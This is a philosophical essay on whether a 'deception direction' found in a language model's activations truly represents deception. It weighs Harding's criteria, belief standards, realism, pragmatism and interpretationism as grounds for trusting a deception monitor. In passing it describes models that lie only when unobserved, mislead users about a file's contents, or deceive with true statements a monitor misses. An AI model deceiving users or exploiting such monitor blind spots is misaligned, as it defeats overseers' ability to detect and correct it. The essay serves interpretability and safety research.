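Whether the direction represents deception depends partly on how much the word "represents" requires. *Use and usability* (2026) describes several concepts of representation, and the least demanding one includes any internal state that carries information about something. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a working probe is enough to show that the deception direction represents deception. Machine-learning researchers often use the word about as loosely. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that these researchers make the term empty by calling almost any causal step between a network's input and output a representation.

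In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter standard for language models. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* paraphrases it, a pattern of activations represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The pattern carries enough information about Z for researchers to train a successful probe.
- **Use.** The model uses this information for its task, so removing it makes the model perform worse.
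- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can be wrong about Z. If researchers patch in the information from an input that has Z, the model becomes more likely to mistake an input without Z for one that has it.

Researchers can measure information as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here H is entropy, the measure of spread that Heap and colleagues applied to SAE entries. Suppose half the texts in a set are deceptive, and the feature is active on 80% of the deceptive texts and 20% of the honest ones. Checking the feature reduces the uncertainty about whether a text is deceptive from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits, so the feature carries about 0.28 bits of information about deception.

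Mutual information cannot identify a representation, because it is the same in both directions. If a feature carries 0.28 bits of information about whether a text is deceptive, then whether the text is deceptive carries 0.28 bits about the feature, but nobody thinks the text represents the feature. Mutual information also cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. If all the deceptive texts contain false statements and none of the honest ones do, the feature carries 0.28 bits about falsehood as well.

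Yetman therefore requires that a system's use of a state depend on the information the state carries. A visitor can use a map to find a street or to soak up spilled milk, but only finding the street depends on what the map shows. Similarly, changing a deception feature should alter the model's behaviour in ways that make sense if the feature is about deception. If the model merely becomes less fluent, the researcher has shown that the feature affects behaviour, but not that the model uses it as information about deception. Yetman also requires the behaviour to be robust, meaning that small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt it.

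In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman leaves out Harding's third criterion, that misrepresentation should explain failure. Whether a representation leads to success depends on how the system uses it, and someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will still get lost. Yetman therefore sees no need for a test of error. The possibility of error is still useful to researchers, because a state that represents deception would be wrong in different cases from one that represents falsehood.

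### Which criteria can be checked without assuming the content

The researcher can check Harding's information criterion without assuming anything about what the model represents, since she labelled the texts herself. She can also check the use criterion if she decides beforehand what to change and which behaviour to measure. But if deception and falsehood always occur together in her texts, she can't use either test to tell them apart.

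The misrepresentation criterion is harder to apply. Patching a feature and observing the output is an ordinary intervention, but calling the result a mistake about deception assumes that the feature represents deception. Suppose the feature becomes active on a story in which a guide honestly but wrongly tells a tourist that a museum is open. This activation is an error if the feature represents deception, but correct if it represents falsehood. A researcher could also avoid counting it as an error by saying that the feature represents "deception or honest mistakes". If she widens the content after every failure, she is protecting her claim from evidence, as Weber did when he redescribed his waves.

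The same difficulty affects an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). The paper describes a hypothetical network that almost matches an algorithm for checking whether two inputs are the same. It suggests that where the network departs from the algorithm, it is misrepresenting different inputs as the same. This description, though natural, uses the algorithm as the standard of correctness. A more complicated algorithm that included those exceptions would match the network perfectly, leaving no errors to explain.

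Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a higher standard by requiring an error to count as a failure within the system's own organization, not only in an observer's judgement. The researcher could try to test this by continuing the museum story. Suppose the model has advised the tourist not to trust the guide. The story then reveals, without using words such as "mistake" or "lie", that the guide had read an old timetable. If the feature tracks deception, it should become inactive as the model processes this, and the model should stop warning about the guide's honesty. If the feature tracks falsehood, it should stay active whenever the model processes the guide's statement, because the museum is still closed.

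She could then repeat the run while holding the feature at its earlier value. If the warning now persists, the model's correction depends on the feature becoming inactive, which would be evidence that the model itself treats the earlier activation as something to correct. The test relies on a theory of deception, on which honest mistakes don't count as deception and deceivers deserve less trust, but the theory doesn't guarantee the result. The researcher needs to know what result to expect for each possible content, but she doesn't need to know in advance which content the feature has.

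Even a positive result would not settle whether the feature represents deception itself or how people write about it. Williams and colleagues ask this about language models in general, which might represent real-world causes or only how words occur together. According to *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, philosophers widely agree that representations are physical states with causal links to the world and that natural selection has given them the function of carrying information about it. A language model gets most of its information from text people wrote, and it has not undergone natural selection. Training might play a similar role, but someone would have to show that it selects states for tracking the world and not just people's descriptions of it.

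### Standards for belief

To show that a model is deceiving its user, the researcher also needs evidence of what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that truth probes failed on negated statements. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for an internal representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the representation to match the facts on subjects the model could be expected to know about. Researchers can measure this, but only by assuming that the model's beliefs on those subjects are mostly true. Coherence requires the representation to follow the rules of logic or probability. For example, the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Researchers can check this without knowing which statements are true, but a direction that gave every affirmative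 sentence a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1 would pass even if it had nothing to do with belief. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a model to be approximately coherent, so they don't regard coherence as sufficient.

Uniformity means the model represents belief the same way across subjects. Researchers could then find a belief direction on subjects where they know the answers and use it on subjects where they don't. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to be only partly uniform, which fits the mixed results on truth directions. Finally, the model must use the representation, which researchers can test by intervening on it.

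A direction that met all four standards would be a much better candidate for belief than one that met only accuracy, but it might still track what most texts assert rather than what the model believes. To tell these apart, researchers would need topics on which the model's behaviour shows that it disagrees with most of its training text. If a direction failed the standards, that would not prove that the model has no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation.

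Chalmers suggests avoiding part of this dispute by using less demanding terms. A thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70, whether or not anyone would say it believes or wants anything. Similarly, researchers could ask what a language model represents and what goals it has without first deciding whether it has a mind.

### Inference to the best explanation

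Realists hold that researchers should believe in representations if representations best explain the evidence. The best-known argument of this kind is the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. According to this argument, the success of scientific theories in predicting new phenomena would be a miracle if the theories were not at least approximately true and the entities they posit did not exist.

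Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They first argue that neural networks could hardly predict new cases so well unless their internal structure corresponded roughly to structure in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation of a network successfully predicts the activations at every layer, it probably matches how the network works. A realist can therefore accept the demand for independent evidence and try to meet it with predictions that would probably fail if the explanation were false.

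The no-miracles argument can go wrong if most of the explanations researchers try are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate explanations are correct and all 100 pass a test, but 5% of the rest also pass by luck. Then 495 incorrect explanations pass too, so an explanation that passes has only about a 17% chance of being correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an earlier version of the argument ignored such base rates, and point to a later version that avoids the error. Interpretability researchers would still need to estimate the base rate, which they can do only for models whose internals they already know.

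The XOR network is a harder case for the realist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network has a unique correct explanation, but two different algorithms passed the swapping test on the XOR network. If only one explanation can be correct, at least one incorrect explanation passed. Larger networks with more tasks may be different, but someone has to show this before using success as evidence for one explanation.

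The argument also gives limited support to claims about what a model represents. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it to researchers' explanations, one of their premises is that the activations are representations by Harding's criteria, so the argument can't be independent evidence that they are. Their case for representation has to come from the network's own success. A language model's success consists largely of predicting text, which is more direct evidence that the model has captured regularities in text than that it represents the things the text is about.

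### Pragmatism

A pragmatist would ask only whether calling the direction a deception feature helps people predict and control the model. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, argues that a pattern of activations exists only insofar as it is useful for prediction, and that nobody should trust such a pattern until they have strengthened or weakened it and seen what the model does. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified three of five influential machine-learning papers as treating representations as useful constructions. But one person classified them all, and five papers are too few to establish what view prevails in the field.

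Someone can be a pragmatist about content and a realist about vehicles. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, attribute this combination to the philosopher Frances Egan, who denies that any substantive relation of representing holds between an internal state and what it is about. On a view like hers, the deception direction could be a real part of the model, while "deception" would be a description researchers choose because it serves their purposes. Evidence from interventions would support the claim that the direction is real, and researchers would not have to discover a single correct content for it.

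Pragmatism makes the demand for independence easier to meet, because the researcher only has to show that the label is useful, not that it is true. She still has to show this on texts she did not use to choose the label.

The main objection to pragmatism is that success in the cases tested so far doesn't show where a label will stop working. "Deception" and "falsehood" are equally useful labels until the model misleads someone with a true statement. A pragmatist can then switch labels, but a deception monitor may already have missed that deception. A realist would say that researchers should find out why a label works before relying on it in untested situations. The pragmatist can accept this advice, because knowing why a label works also improves prediction, but would then be investigating much the same questions as the realist.

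### Interpretationism

Interpretationists look for beliefs and intentions in what the whole system does. Chalmers traces the idea to the problem of "radical interpretation", which Donald Davidson and David Lewis discussed in the 1970s. Lewis imagined trying to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, without knowing any of this at the start. Lewis's interpreter may use every physical fact about Karl, but Davidson's may use only Karl's behaviour. Daniel Dennett similarly holds that beliefs are real because attributing them predicts behaviour, even if no single part of the brain corresponds to each belief.

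On this view, the researcher would be wrong to look for deception in a single direction. Suppose a model tells its user that a file is empty but uses figures from that file in its own calculations. The best interpretation is probably that the model believes the file isn't empty. If it also steers the user away from opening the file, the best interpretation also includes an intention to mislead. This evidence doesn't depend on how any feature is labelled, so an interpretationist can use it as an independent check on a deception monitor.

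One objection is that a system's behaviour provides too little evidence of how the system produces it. Yetman contrasts representation with memorisation and table look-up. If a huge table of stored answers produced the same behaviour as a reasoning system in every situation, an interpreter restricted to behaviour would have to attribute the same beliefs to both. Lewis's interpreter could tell them apart by examining their internal workings.

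Deception poses a more practical problem, because a model that lies only when nobody can check will look honest in all the behaviour that researchers observe. They want to look inside the model because they cannot rely on that behaviour. Lewis's version lets them do this, but they still need a way to decide what the activations mean, which was the original problem. Interpretationism works better for testing features on models that researchers have already caught lying.

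### Scepticism about representation

Sceptics doubt that talk of representation adds anything to a causal explanation. Some philosophers explain intelligent behaviour with dynamical systems or neural oscillators instead of internal states that stand for things. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to replace the concept of belief with better ones, and Goedecke notes that someone could expect the same of the concepts interpretability researchers now use.

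Wu doubts the theories of representation themselves. Many of them explain what a state represents in a system that already has representations, but Wu argues that they don't explain how a system without any could first acquire them. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, for example, a state that merely carries information becomes a representation through learning. Wu objects that this learning already requires a system with the right organization. If Wu is right, philosophers have no theory they could use to determine whether training turned a language model into something that represents, but that would not show that language models lack representations.

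The strictest demand for independence comes from a sceptic, who can describe any intervention on the deception direction as a change in some numbers that caused a change in the output. If that description predicts the result just as well, the result does not favour the claim that the direction represents deception over the claim that it is only a cause (the likelihood ratio is 1). Repeating such experiments on more directions and models would then not help.

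Yetman replies that representations explain behaviour that stays the same when its causes vary. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from different starting points and around different obstacles. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers all these cases, whereas an account of its nerves and muscles would differ for each route. Similarly, one direction might be active when a model misleads someone by leaving out a fact, by bluffing at cards or by lying in Japanese, and suppressing it might make the model behave more honestly in each case. The claim that the direction represents deception would then cover all three cases and predict what should happen in a fourth.

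A sceptic could replace the claim about representation with a causal generalisation, that this direction is active when the model misleads someone and that suppressing it stops the misleading. But that generalisation already groups the cases as deception, a common feature that a list of activations and output words would not reveal. If the sceptic also accepts the predictions about when the model will correct itself, as in the museum story, then the sceptic and Yetman expect the same results from every experiment described here. They would still disagree about whether to call the direction a representation, but the researcher could build her monitor without an answer to that question.
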